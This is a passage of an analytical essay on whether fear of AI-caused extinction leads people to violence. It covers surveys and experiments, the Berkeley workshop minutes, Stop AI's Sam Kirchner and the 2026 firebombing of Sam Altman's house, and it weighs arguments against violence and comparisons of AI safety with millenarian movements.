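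### How much nearness matters

StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that beliefs about the end of the world accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16% of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. These are respectable figures for a survey of attitudes, but they cover all the beliefs together, so they don't isolate the effect of expecting the end soon. Neither perceived severity nor risk tolerance is a measure of support for extreme action. StudyFinds also compares these figures with one of less than 6% for political conservatism, which is misleading because that figure is the share of variation in end-of-world beliefs that conservatism explains.

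"Near" also meant a much longer period than it does in the debate about AI. Felton reports that 28.9% of participants agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. Their average age was about 50, and a 50-year-old American can expect to live roughly another thirty years. Younger participants were more likely to agree, but they also have more years left, so a 20-year-old who agreed may have expected a later end than a 70-year-old who didn't. Lifland and his colleagues, by contrast, disagree about which AI systems will exist before 2028. A link between support for extreme measures and expecting the end within decades is weak evidence about people who think they have two years left.

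Participants also meant different things by the end of the world. Billet told the German broadcaster DW (*American apocalypse*, 2026) that some people mean human extinction, others the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and others a comet or solar flare destroying the Earth. Only about a fifth of the sample, roughly 280 people, answered questions about technological risk, and that category included disinformation as well as AI. The overall results therefore mostly describe how people respond to dangers other than AI.

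People who thought the end was near also thought the risks were more severe, so they may have supported extreme action because they expected something worse, not because they thought little time was left. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare people who expect equally bad disasters at different dates. They would also need to ask participants whether ordinary politics could still work, because someone who has given up on Congress may favour martial law however much time they think is left.

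The researchers assigned the risks at random, but participants arrived with their own beliefs about the end. The links between those beliefs and support for drastic measures remained after the researchers controlled for neuroticism and political conservatism. Some other trait could still produce both, and distrust of institutions is an obvious candidate.

Other national polls have found that between 29 and 39% of Americans think they are living in the end times. Even the lower figure implies more than 70 million adults. Almost none of them have attacked anyone because of this belief, which suggests that it is not enough on its own to make someone violent.

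### Despair, good and evil, and activism

In early 2013, Randle and Eckersley asked 2,073 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia how they thought one should respond to a bad future (*Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*, 2015). Of these, 54% put the chance that "our existing way of life" would end within a century at 50% or higher, and 24% said the same of human extinction.

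Participants then said whether they agreed with six statements, which expressed strong and weak versions of what Randle and Eckersley call nihilism, fundamentalism and activism. The table gives the percentage who agreed with the strong versions, grouped by how likely they thought each disaster was.

| Statement | Way of life ends: below 50% | Way of life ends: 50% or more | Extinction: below 50% | Extinction: 50% or more |
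|---|---|---|---|---|
| The future looks grim, so we should look after ourselves and those we love (nihilism) | 42 | 52 | 44 | 60 |
| We are facing a final conflict between good and evil (fundamentalism) | 27 | 44 | 29 | 58 |
| We need to transform our worldview and way of life (activism) | 77 | 79 | 78 | 77 |

People who thought extinction likely were twice as likely to believe in a final conflict between good and evil. Some of this overlap comes from the wording of the question, because such a conflict is itself a way for the world to end. Scholars of violent sects treat dividing the world into good and evil as a warning sign, but the statement didn't specify who would do the fighting, which mattered so much in Münster, and nobody asked the participants whether they would support force.

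Support for activism hardly varied with fear. Randle and Eckersley suggest that people think humanity needs to change profoundly even if they don't expect disaster. They also warn that the three responses overlap. Among those who thought their way of life would probably end, 79% supported activism and 52% supported nihilism, so many must have supported both. Wanting to protect one's family is also a mild kind of nihilism.

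This survey also measured how likely people thought a disaster was within a century, but not how soon they expected it, so it is better evidence about pessimism than about urgency.

### Pinker's use of the survey

The psychologist Steven Pinker cited these results in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) to argue that constant talk of doom makes people fatalistic. He wrote that a majority of those who thought their way of life would probably end within a century agreed that people should focus on looking after themselves and those they love. This is accurate (52% agreed) but misleading, because 42% of the more hopeful participants agreed too, and a much larger majority of the fearful ones wanted to transform society.

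Émile Torres, who at the time still defended research on existential risk, answered Pinker at length. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* argues that fear can be "a great motivator" and gives Torres's personal experience as an example. The survey's own figures on activism would have made a stronger reply. In the first part of the critique, Torres more generally accuses Pinker of picking facts that suit him from sources that also contain contrary ones, a charge that fits this case. Pinker answered a later article by Torres in an email, which a biologist published on his own blog, Why Evolution Is True, as *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). In the email, Pinker defended his quotations from other writers and said he had used one to introduce the topic of "fatalism and its dangers", but he did not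 discuss the survey.

In his chapter, Pinker also raises the opposite worry, that fear of catastrophe leads governments to use too much force. His examples are the mythical "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, which set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which President George W. Bush justified by saying that the United States could not wait for proof that might come as a mushroom cloud. Torres replies that Bush's claims were politically motivated and often dishonest, unlike the sober warnings of scientists. This distinction between speakers is fair, but the public can react the same way to a false alarm as to a sound one.

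Torres's best counterexample is the hole in the ozone layer, because alarm about it led to rapid and drastic action without violence. Scientists warned of disaster in the 1980s, and governments responded with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty that phased out the chemicals responsible.

Billet's findings fit Pinker's second worry better than his first, at least among people who think humans will cause the end. Belief in divine control seems to make people more passive, though the evidence is unsettled even on climate change, the most studied case. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* (2026) calls the research on end-times beliefs and climate attitudes "mixed", and cites a study of young evangelicals who saw the apocalypse more as a chance for renewal than as outright destruction.

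### Experiments that remind people of danger

Experiments can show causes because researchers decide at random who gets frightened. The best-known experiments on support for violence come from terror management theory, which holds that people defend their own culture more fiercely when they think about death. *Mortality Salience, Martyrdom, and Military Might* (Pyszczynski, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2006) reports two of them. In the first, Iranian students answered questions about either their own deaths or another unpleasant subject. Those who had thought about death preferred a fellow student who supported suicide attacks on Americans, while the others preferred one who opposed them. In the second, thinking about death made conservative American students, but not liberal ones, more supportive of military attacks that could kill thousands of civilians.

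Fritsche, Cohrs and colleagues (2012) found in *Global warming is breeding social conflict* that reminding participants in Germany and Britain how climate change might harm their own country led them to express more authoritarian attitudes.

*Many Labs 4* (2022), by Klein, Cook and colleagues, repeated a classic 1994 experiment in 21 laboratories. In the original, Americans who thought about death became more hostile to a critic of their country. The replication found almost no effect, whether or not the original researchers had helped design the new version. Some terror management researchers objected that the team had departed from its registered plan and that following the plan would have revealed an effect. The failed replication doesn't directly refute the Iranian result, because the 1994 experiment did not ask about violence, but it weakens the theory that predicted that result. The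 Iranian result also came from a small sample.

These experiments also provide little evidence about deadlines, because a reminder of death does not make it seem any closer. Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues, in *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine*, came nearer to the subject by giving people an article that predicted the end of humanity, but they measured how strongly people resisted the prediction. In the first two studies, firm believers in an immortal soul resisted it less than others did. In the next three, they resisted it more after thinking about symbolic immortality, such as living on through one's work. A direct test of urgency would tell some participants that a disaster was two years away and others that it was thirty years away, then ask both groups what they would be willing to do about it.

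### Surveys about AI

Pollsters have asked when people expect an AI catastrophe and whether they support bans on AI, but testing for a link between the two requires both answers from the same people. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) asked Swedes whether AI would lead to superintelligent machines that humans could not control. Those who said yes chose when, from less than a year away to more than twenty years away. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked people whether they supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and a global ban on data centres large enough to train it. It averaged these answers with one about banning sentient robots, so a high score could reflect concern for the machines as well as fear of them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opens with questions about how risky and how predictable AI is, whether it needs regulation, and whether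 countries should cooperate even if they lose some sovereignty, but none about when the danger will arrive.

These questions would be easy to combine, and the analysis could then separate people who fear superintelligence next year from people who fear it in twenty years. But it would still cover only lawful force, and someone who wants a global ban on large data centres may be horrified by a lone person setting fire to one.

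Public opinion is also a poor guide to the views of the people who write AI strategy. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and the public the same questions. It found that 66% of the researchers considered outright government bans unacceptable, compared with 41% of the public, and that 41% of the researchers wanted immediate regulation, compared with 66% of the public. The questions were about AI systems that might have experiences of their own, so the figures don't apply directly to extinction. Researchers could also lose their careers if there were a ban, and some of those who favour one may already have left the field.

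A survey is unlikely to find the rare people who would commit violence to prevent a catastrophe. If one adult in 10,000 would do so, a random sample of 1,409 would have an 87% chance of including none of them, and anyone it did include would have good reason to lie. Average attitudes are useful for predicting whether a treaty could pass, because a treaty depends on what most people will support. They are less useful for predicting an attack, because it needs only one person, whose attitudes may be far from average.

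## Have people who fear AI catastrophe turned to violence?

By December 2026, prosecutors had linked one serious attack to fear of extinction by AI: the firebombing of Sam Altman's house in April. The attack injured nobody, and the man accused of it pleaded not guilty. Before that, there had been violent talk at a workshop, and an activist who had reportedly given up on nonviolence had disappeared.

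### The Berkeley minutes

In late 2022, an invitation-only AI safety workshop took place in Berkeley, California. Its first funding came from the FTX Future Fund, cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried's charity. In February 2023, someone leaked the minutes to Émile Torres, who quoted them in Truthdig.

Somebody proposed "be Ted Kaczynski" under a heading about building aligned AI before unaligned AI kills everyone. Kaczynski was an American who killed three people in a bombing campaign against modern technology. A later entry, which ended with "lol", was a suggestion to send bombs to DeepMind and OpenAI, and another was "We kill all AI researchers". Participants noted that such proposals could be "harmful for AI governance", and that a world without AGI would lose the benefits an aligned one might bring.

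Torres admits it isn't clear how serious anyone was, but thinks the discussion shows that talk of violence was becoming normal. The "lol" suggests that at least one person was joking. The objections are more worrying than the jokes because, as Torres reports them, they concern the field's reputation and the benefits of AI, and nobody mentions that killing researchers would be wrong. But Torres chose the extracts, and people who take minutes rarely write down what everyone present takes for granted.

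The leaker was worried about threats that Torres had received. One message, whose sender has not been identified, warned that "an EA superhero will break your kneecaps". EA stands for effective altruism, the charitable movement that has funded much AI safety work. Torres was a critic of the community, not an AI developer.

### Sam Kirchner and Stop AI

Stop AI is a small group in the San Francisco Bay Area that blocks the doors of AI companies and accepts arrest for it. It has always had a policy of nonviolence, which also forbids violence against property. Police arrested Sam Kirchner, then one of its leaders, in February 2025 for blocking the doors of an OpenAI office. In a statement that Techdirt quotes, Kirchner compared letting OpenAI develop superintelligence to allowing the murder of people he loved and of everyone else on earth.

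In November 2025 he told colleagues that the movement was going too slowly. One of them remembers him saying, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me." After what members describe as a violent confrontation, the group expelled him and called the San Francisco police about what he might do next, but nothing came of the call. On 21 November he failed to appear in court with two other Stop AI defendants. Members went to his flat in West Oakland, found it unlocked and empty, and contacted the police again. OpenAI locked down its offices, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. Another AI safety advocate warned AI companies' security teams by phone.

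The missed hearing and the warrant are on record. The confrontation and the remark about nonviolence come from his former colleagues' account, which no court has examined. Nobody has shown that he planned an attack. The advocate who phoned the companies wrote in April 2026 that the attack on Altman's house was the first violent act in the name of AI safety that they knew of.

If his colleagues remember correctly, Kirchner complained that peaceful methods took too long, which makes him the closest this record comes to an example of urgency pushing someone towards force. But his colleagues, who also expected superintelligence to kill everyone and had also risked jail to stop it, expelled him and reported him to the police.

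### The attack on Sam Altman's house

The fullest public account of the attack is an FBI agent's sworn statement in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026). According to the statement, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's property in San Francisco at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, setting fire to the top of a gate. At about 5 a.m. he struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at the scene.

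They found a three-part document on him, and he appears to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day. The first part, "Your Last Warning", said its author had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. It also said anyone who advocates killing "must lead by example". The second part was about "our impending extinction". The third, a letter to Altman, said that if he survived, he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself.

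Cameras recorded both scenes. The claims about who wrote the document and what the attacker intended remain allegations until a court decides them. The affidavit only has to show probable cause, and Villalobos states that it leaves out facts not needed for that purpose.

California prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempted arson and with trying to murder Altman and a security guard. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He also faces two federal charges, and the US attorney said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism.

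Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reports that his public defender, Diamond Ward, called the attack "a property crime at best". She told a judge that he had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis. Courthouse News reports that a prosecutor complained of receiving a doctor's report that was mostly blacked out. The defendant pleaded not guilty on 5 May. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were trying to identify a young woman who they thought might be a co-conspirator. She had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout.

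At a hearing on 8 July, Ward said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, or treatment instead of prosecution, but that the defence was not asking for it at that stage. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to determine whether there is enough evidence for a trial. As of the July hearing, no court had ruled on the charges.

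An FBI official called the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious". The hotel records support "planned", since he first checked in four days before the attack. But people can make plans while psychotic, so the records don't settle the dispute about his mental state. If the defence is right, the case is weak evidence of how fear of extinction affects most people, though it shows that a very ill person may act on an idea that others hold peacefully.

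The case also provides little evidence about deadlines. "Impending" suggests that the author expected extinction soon, but the complaint quotes no date and doesn't indicate whether he had considered slower remedies. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi Mowshowitz guesses that anxiety about Claude Mythos, Anthropic's new model with unusual hacking ability, prompted the attack. Altman wondered whether a critical New Yorker article published a few days earlier had contributed. Neither offers evidence from the accused.

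### Other reasons to attack or threaten

A count of these attacks could mistakenly include unrelated incidents. Two days after the firebombing, the San Francisco Standard reported that Altman's house seemed to have been attacked again, and police arrested two people for negligently firing a gun. OpenAI then said the incident was unrelated to Altman. At about the same time, someone shot at the house of a councilman who had supported a data centre. The motive was unclear, and people oppose data centres for many reasons besides fear of extinction, such as the price of electricity.

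Anger at AI companies is also much more widespread than fear of superintelligence. Mowshowitz found the most frightening reaction to the firebombing in Instagram comments, where people with no apparent connection to AI safety cheered it. He compares them to those who celebrated the murder of United Healthcare's chief executive. He expects most of the concern about violence over AI in the next several years to have nothing to do with extinction. People who lose their jobs to AI could blame someone like Altman without holding any theory about superintelligence.

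Some threats come from the opposite side. The AI critic Gary Marcus said an investor had called for violence against him. Mowshowitz describes accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, calling for violence against people who would delay it. They reason that AI could cure diseases, so anyone who slows it down is a murderer. Enormous hopes for AI can therefore lead people to justify violence, as enormous fears can, because the stakes seem to outweigh an opponent's safety.

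The confrontations that followed in August were illegal but much milder. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that thirteen students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before police removed them. Wynd Kaufmyn, one of Kirchner's former co-defendants, went to jail for locking OpenAI's doors during a protest. *'Regain Your Humanity'* (International Business Times UK, 2026) calls her the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. Blocking a door coerces the people who want to use it, but an occupation that ends when police arrive is closer to the sit-ins of other protest movements than to arson.

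### How AI safety groups responded

Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reported that the two best-known activist groups faced questions because of the attack. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, forbids all illegal action, while Stop AI's members break the law by blocking doors.

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemns the attack and describes the group's contact with the suspect. He had joined its public Discord forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about one that they found ambiguous. He had never held a role in the group, joined a campaign or attended an event. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as is usual after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators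 might want them.

PauseAI argues that frightened people look for something to do, and that without peaceful organisations they would be isolated and desperate, with nobody urging restraint. The accused had access to such an organisation for two years but hardly took part, so Kirchner's case is a better test of this claim. Stop AI did not persuade him to remain peaceful, but because he belonged to a group, people noticed the change in him and could raise the alarm.

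The Future of Life Institute condemned the attack too, as did Yudkowsky and Soares. Mowshowitz thinks nearly all the leading voices in AI safety have behaved well, but he wants a few activists to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil" and to stop saying that companies brought violence on themselves. He also criticised the statement that Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI made after the attack. He thinks people who believe superintelligence would kill everyone should still say so, because that is a claim about cause and effect. In practice, that claim is hard to separate from the accusation, since a listener who accepts the claim may decide on their own that developers are murderers.

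The movement has mostly relied on lawful protest and mild civil disobedience. Hunger strikes are among the strongest measures in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026), a report from San Francisco in early December, which describes a gap between how urgent advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to do anything drastic. In November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings, according to Claims Journal. People who think a court might stop AI have not given up on ordinary remedies, however soon they expect a catastrophe.

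One participant in a forum debate called even hunger strikes borderline violent, because a death would put a terrible burden of guilt on the people who build AI. Another replied that activists already accuse those people of threatening everyone alive, so the guilt would be nothing new. Hunger strikers put moral pressure on others but physically endanger only themselves.

### Does expecting extinction imply violence?

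Many of the people who argued about the attack agreed that anyone who truly believed AI was about to kill everyone would use violence to stop it, but they drew opposite conclusions. Some took this as proof that warnings about extinction are dangerous. One commentator said that people who promote the idea that AI will end humanity were contributing to such attacks and had to stop. Others took it as proof that the warnings are insincere. They taunted Yudkowsky's followers as cowards who condemned violence because they did not believe their own words, and one asked an activist why she didn't bomb a data centre.

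Torres made a more careful version of the argument in 2023, writing that a belief in a future of almost infinite value, combined with a habit of judging acts by their results, could persuade believers that anything is permissible. Torres also worried about what "lone wolves" might do. The April 2026 attack at least resembles what Torres feared, but the published parts of the document mention extinction and not a utopia that AI might bring.

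Thousands of people say that AI may soon kill everyone, and almost none of them has attacked anyone. Similarly, millions of Americans believe that abortion is the murder of a child, and nearly all of them protest, vote or pray. But a very small number have bombed clinics or shot doctors, saying they were preventing murder. A belief of this kind can justify violence to the rare person looking for a justification, and a movement cannot guarantee that nobody will use it that way.

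The engineer John Alioto blames Yudkowsky more directly. In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, a recorded debate with his host, Liron Shapira, Alioto argues that Yudkowsky's phrase about destroying a rogue data centre was violent rhetoric that helped create this moment. Shapira disagrees. Yudkowsky was writing about lawful force by states, and the criminal complaint doesn't mention his article, so there is no public evidence that it influenced the accused.

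### Yudkowsky's reply

In the essay he wrote after the attack, Yudkowsky argued that desperation does not justify attacking one person or company, because doing so would not stop AI. He asked how sure a parent must be that their child has terminal cancer before they start killing puppies, and answered that it doesn't matter, because killing puppies does not cure cancer.

To support this, he argues that if Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to close it down, Google would replace him. If Google stopped its AI research, the researchers would move to other companies. Nvidia already has more buyers than chips, so it would sell a ruined company's share of the chips to someone else. Closing 5% of AI research would not save 5% of lives, he says, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. He compares this to the fear of nuclear war after 1945. People who thought the spread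 of nuclear weapons would kill their families worked for decades on treaties instead of attacking the owners of uranium mines, because only treaties could deal with the problem.

The model of force against cooperation provides a strong answer to someone who thinks Altman's death would stop AI. In the model, a lone attacker has almost no chance (s_F) of averting the catastrophe and adds some risk (h) of making it worse. The attack therefore lowers the odds of survival however short the deadline, even if cooperation has no chance of working.

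One reader thought Yudkowsky had claimed too much by denying that violence has any effect. Violence can be less likely to succeed than peaceful campaigning and still have some effect, and a person tempted by it may dismiss his essay for saying otherwise. Many advocates value even a few months' delay because it might give governments time to agree on a treaty. Someone who shares that hope might think an attack worthwhile if it delayed AI a little. To answer them, Yudkowsky needs to show both that attacks fail to stop AI and that they do harm.

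*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* argues that violence would increase the danger from AI, and gives eighteen reasons. Frightened executives might hurry to finish their systems, and companies might cancel outside audits and treat internal critics as security risks. Governments might move decisions about AI into secret meetings. A treaty on AI would need China, which does not tolerate violence by private groups and might refuse to deal with anyone connected to the AI safety movement.

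Most of these are guesses about how other people would react, and events since April have tested one. The essay predicts that a single violent act would probably brand the whole movement as extremist for good. Some opponents tried to use the attack this way, and Mowshowitz reports that someone at the White House equated talk of extinction with incitement. Yet AI company employees published their "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July and Amodei outlined his legislation in November, so the attack did not make such proposals unmentionable. But this was a mild test, because nobody was hurt and every major group condemned the attack at once, and a murder might have had a different effect.

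A reader of the same essay objected that it focuses on violence against researchers and barely covers attacks on equipment. But several of its reasons against violence apply to both, including the police response, the end of talks with China, and the risk of killing bystanders, such as hospital patients, who depend on the same computers.

In his reply, Yudkowsky also assumes that the attacker wants to stop AI by removing one obstacle. In the document from the Altman case, the stated purpose was instead to set an example for others to follow. Some readers suggested that an attacker might hope to show how serious the danger is, or to frighten other executives into quitting. Pointing out that OpenAI would appoint a new chief executive does not answer someone with these aims, who needs evidence about whether violence wins people over.

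Desperation may also matter more than Yudkowsky allows, because it can make a useless attack look useful to the person planning it. His own rule against seizing power for the greater good rests on the idea that people misjudge such plans in their own favour. An argument that depends on readers calculating the consequences correctly will be least reliable with the people most likely to act.

### Is it enough to say that violence would not work?

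Some readers were uneasy that Yudkowsky had written much more about whether violence works than about whether it is wrong. If the only objection to killing Altman is that someone would replace him, a person who found an irreplaceable target would have no reason to hold back. When people on social media asked whether he would approve of terrorism that worked, Yudkowsky said no and referred them to his 2008 essay on why good ends don't justify such means among humans.

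He emphasized that violence is ineffective because, he wrote, moral objections would be enough for some good people but not others, while its ineffectiveness gives everyone a reason to reject it. Mowshowitz adds that people dwell on ineffectiveness because it isn't obvious, and that it is unfair to assume a writer who gives a practical reason has no moral one. Mowshowitz gives both reasons himself, writing that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective".

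That defence is fair to most advocates. Critics have somewhat more reason to press Yudkowsky, because his main stated objection to openly bombing the Wuhan laboratory was that it would damage his credibility. Unlike Mowshowitz's version, the practical argument depends on facts about the AI industry that could change, such as how easily companies can replace people and chips. A rule against murder would still hold if they did, so anyone who wants restraint to last should state the rule first and the practical argument second.

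### Does violent protest work?

Yudkowsky also writes that movements committed to nonviolence reach their goals more often, at least in states with a functioning police force. The best-known evidence is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, which members of Stop AI liked to cite. The book compares 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and finds that 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

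These campaigns tried to overthrow a government, drive out an occupying power or win independence, and laws on AI are a much narrower aim. The comparison may also make nonviolence look more effective than it is, because people may choose peaceful methods where the government is already weak and take up arms where it shoots at peaceful crowds. One participant in the debate about Yudkowsky's essay argued that most recent civil wars began that way. If so, some campaigns counted as failures of violence began as peaceful protests that a brutal state suppressed. Others cited the American and Russian revolutions as violent successes, though both fall outside Yudkowsky's claim if neither state had effective policing.

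The violent campaigns in the book were mostly insurgencies with large numbers of fighters, so their 26% success rate does not estimate the chance that one man's attack on an AI company would succeed.

Orazani and colleagues (2021) studied whether protest wins people over, which is closer to the attacker's supposed aim. They combined the results of experiments in which people read about real or invented protests and then said how they felt about the protesters' cause. Nonviolent protest raised support by 0.25 standard deviations. This means that about 57% of the time, a random person who had read about a nonviolent protest would be more favourable than a random person who had not. The estimate for violent protest was −0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.12, so it was not statistically significant.

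The figures provide no evidence that violence wins sympathy. They also don't confirm Yudkowsky's claim that it drives sympathy away, because the interval includes a small gain as well as a larger loss. But a movement that turns violent clearly gives up the support that peaceful protest would have won.

Critics of this research point out that reading a news story in an experiment differs greatly from living near a violent group. A group that people fear can stop them from calling it violent, or turn their anger against its opponents, and a questionnaire about a protest would not measure either effect. But intimidation on this scale takes an organisation that can survive police efforts to break it up, and nobody in AI safety has one or has tried to build one.

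Publication bias is harder to answer. Few researchers want to publish a paper showing that violent protest works, and reviewers may not want to approve one. The same pressure affects the debate among advocates. One of two AI models asked to criticise *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* suggested including the best case for violence. The essay leaves it out for fear that people would quote it out of context or take it for the essay's real message. That was prudent, but it means the arguments against violence in this field have faced fewer serious challenges than most.

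A few environmental activists committed arson or sabotage that injured people, and the word "ecoterrorist" has followed their mostly peaceful movement ever since. One reader thought this did little damage to the movement, because the public can tell the radical groups from mainstream climate campaigners. AI safety has less of this protection because it is a much smaller movement and most people have never met anyone in it, so a single attacker may be the first person in it they hear about.

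## Is AI safety a millenarian movement, and do the historical lessons apply to it?

On the day someone firebombed Sam Altman's house, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" and posted a photograph of Charles Manson, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). Scholars have compared ideas about AI with religious ones for nearly twenty years, and more carefully than Andreessen did. But some apply the comparison to people who fear AI, and others to people who expect it to make them immortal.

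### The case for the likeness

The religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identified three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and purified bodies to live in it. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, found the same pattern in books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both men complained that people learn slowly, forget quickly and die, and predicted that people would soon copy their minds into machines, live forever and even resurrect the dead as simulations. Geraci was describing a hope of immortality rather than a fear of extinction.

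James Hughes covers fears as well as hopes in his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Nick Bostrom co-edited. He lists four biases that millennial thinking brings to the subject. The example about Kurzweil in the table comes from Hughes, and the other examples apply his list to the present debate.

| Bias | The error | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Utopian | Too much confidence in a wonderful outcome | Kurzweil's claim that wars and depressions never slowed technological progress |
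| Apocalyptic | Too much confidence in a terrible outcome | Treating extinction by AI as certain |
| Fatalist | Believing that nothing people do will matter | Assuming that nobody can slow the AI race |
| Messianic | Believing that certain people or projects have a unique part in saving the world | A company that trusts only itself to build superintelligence |

Hughes argues that people with any of these biases underrate what governments and collective action can achieve. If politics seems too slow to them, they may accept authoritarian leaders or violence to get quick results. They also tend to divide everyone into friends and enemies of the coming change. He expected violence wherever believers gave particular scientists or companies a special role in their story, as the Unabomber did with engineers. The document in the Altman case listed executives' names and addresses, which fits that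 prediction. In a later article for the journal Zygon, Hughes warned that violent confrontation was becoming more likely because all sides thought the fate of humanity was at stake.

The same biases can make people passive. Hughes notes that Christians who expect the world to get worse until Christ returns are generally fatalists who try only to save souls. Yudkowsky sounded like a fatalist in April 2022, when he announced that MIRI would help humanity "die with dignity", but he told readers to keep working and warned them against desperate schemes.

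Hughes also thinks millennial anxiety can be useful. Before 2000, programmers feared that old software would mistake the new year for 1900 and shut down power stations and air traffic control. Some people bought guns and generators, but governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and replacements. Little went wrong. Many analysts credit the repairs, though others still dispute how many were necessary.

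Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru make a more hostile comparison. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four look forward to technology that transforms human beings or replaces them with something greater. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a 2023 conversation between them, Torres says that people who fear AI and people who want to speed it up imagine the same future of immortal digital minds spreading through space. The two groups disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone first.

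Because of this vision, Torres worries that believers who judge acts by their results will think almost any harm is small compared with losing such a future. Gebru recalls first hearing this kind of argument more than a decade earlier, applied to a tiny chance of a hostile superintelligence. She and Torres also trace these movements to eugenics, and *Whose Safety?* (2026) builds on that claim to argue that AI safety makes anti-Black racism harder to address. That criticism is about whose interests the field serves, and has little bearing on whether fear leads people to use force.

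### Who promises paradise?

Fauria (2025) explains in *AI apocalypse?* that the Greek word "apocalypse" means "revelation" and that ancient apocalyptic texts encouraged people in times of persecution by promising them a new world. By this standard, the most apocalyptic writing about AI comes from people who are selling it or looking forward to it. Dario Amodei has described a future in which, if all goes well, AI defeats most diseases and lifts billions of people out of poverty within five to ten years. When a reporter asked Kurzweil whether AI was his religion, he eventually said yes.

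The physicist Max Tegmark told Fauria that the heads of the four big American AI companies were like prophets with different gospels but the same message, that AI is "so dangerous and so scary that I have to do it and nobody else". This message is an example of Hughes's messianic bias, and it is also the argument for racing to be first. Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *Prophetic memory*, also write of "a new breed of prophets" in the AI industry. Unlike William Miller, who could only wait for the event he predicted, these prophets are building what they predict.

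Promises of abundance also attract investors. Geraci points out that such visions made little money twenty years ago, whereas Altman now has a financial reason to say that AGI is near. Natasha Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) extends this suspicion to the companies' warnings. When Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk called for a slowdown in September, she described their warnings as "millenarian narratives" that distracted from the growing opposition to data centres. She doesn't claim to know what the executives believe, and a warning that benefits the speaker can still be correct.

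In Wessinger's terms, the promise of abundance is closest to progressive millennialism, in which people build the perfected world with superhuman help. The campaign to prevent extinction is closest to avertive apocalypticism. Some people, including Amodei, fit both categories. The label "millenarian" therefore fits parts of AI safety loosely and parts of the AI industry rather better.

### How good are the replies?

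Defenders answer first that a forecast can resemble a prophecy and still be true. Ruby Thelot's argument in *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) is a good test of this reply. Thelot divides millenarian stories into six stages: a spoiled world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. Thelot finds all six in talk about AI and infers that the warnings mainly express old anxieties, so policymakers can give them less weight.

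A threat can fit the millenarian pattern and still be real. Thelot counts scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second as a secular version of the rescue, so a real asteroid would fit much of the pattern too. The six stages also combine the views of two groups, since the utopia comes mostly from optimists and the threat from people who fear AI. Mascareño (2024), in *Contemporary visions of the next apocalypse*, finds the same pattern in responses to climate change, which scientists have measured.

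Thelot also cites a list of more than 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse, which is a good reason to distrust anyone who calculates the date from scripture. The list is weaker evidence against predictions of human extinction, because if one of those had come true, nobody would be left to keep the list. The reply therefore defends the forecast, but it doesn't address the worry about force, since people can act violently on true beliefs as well as false ones.

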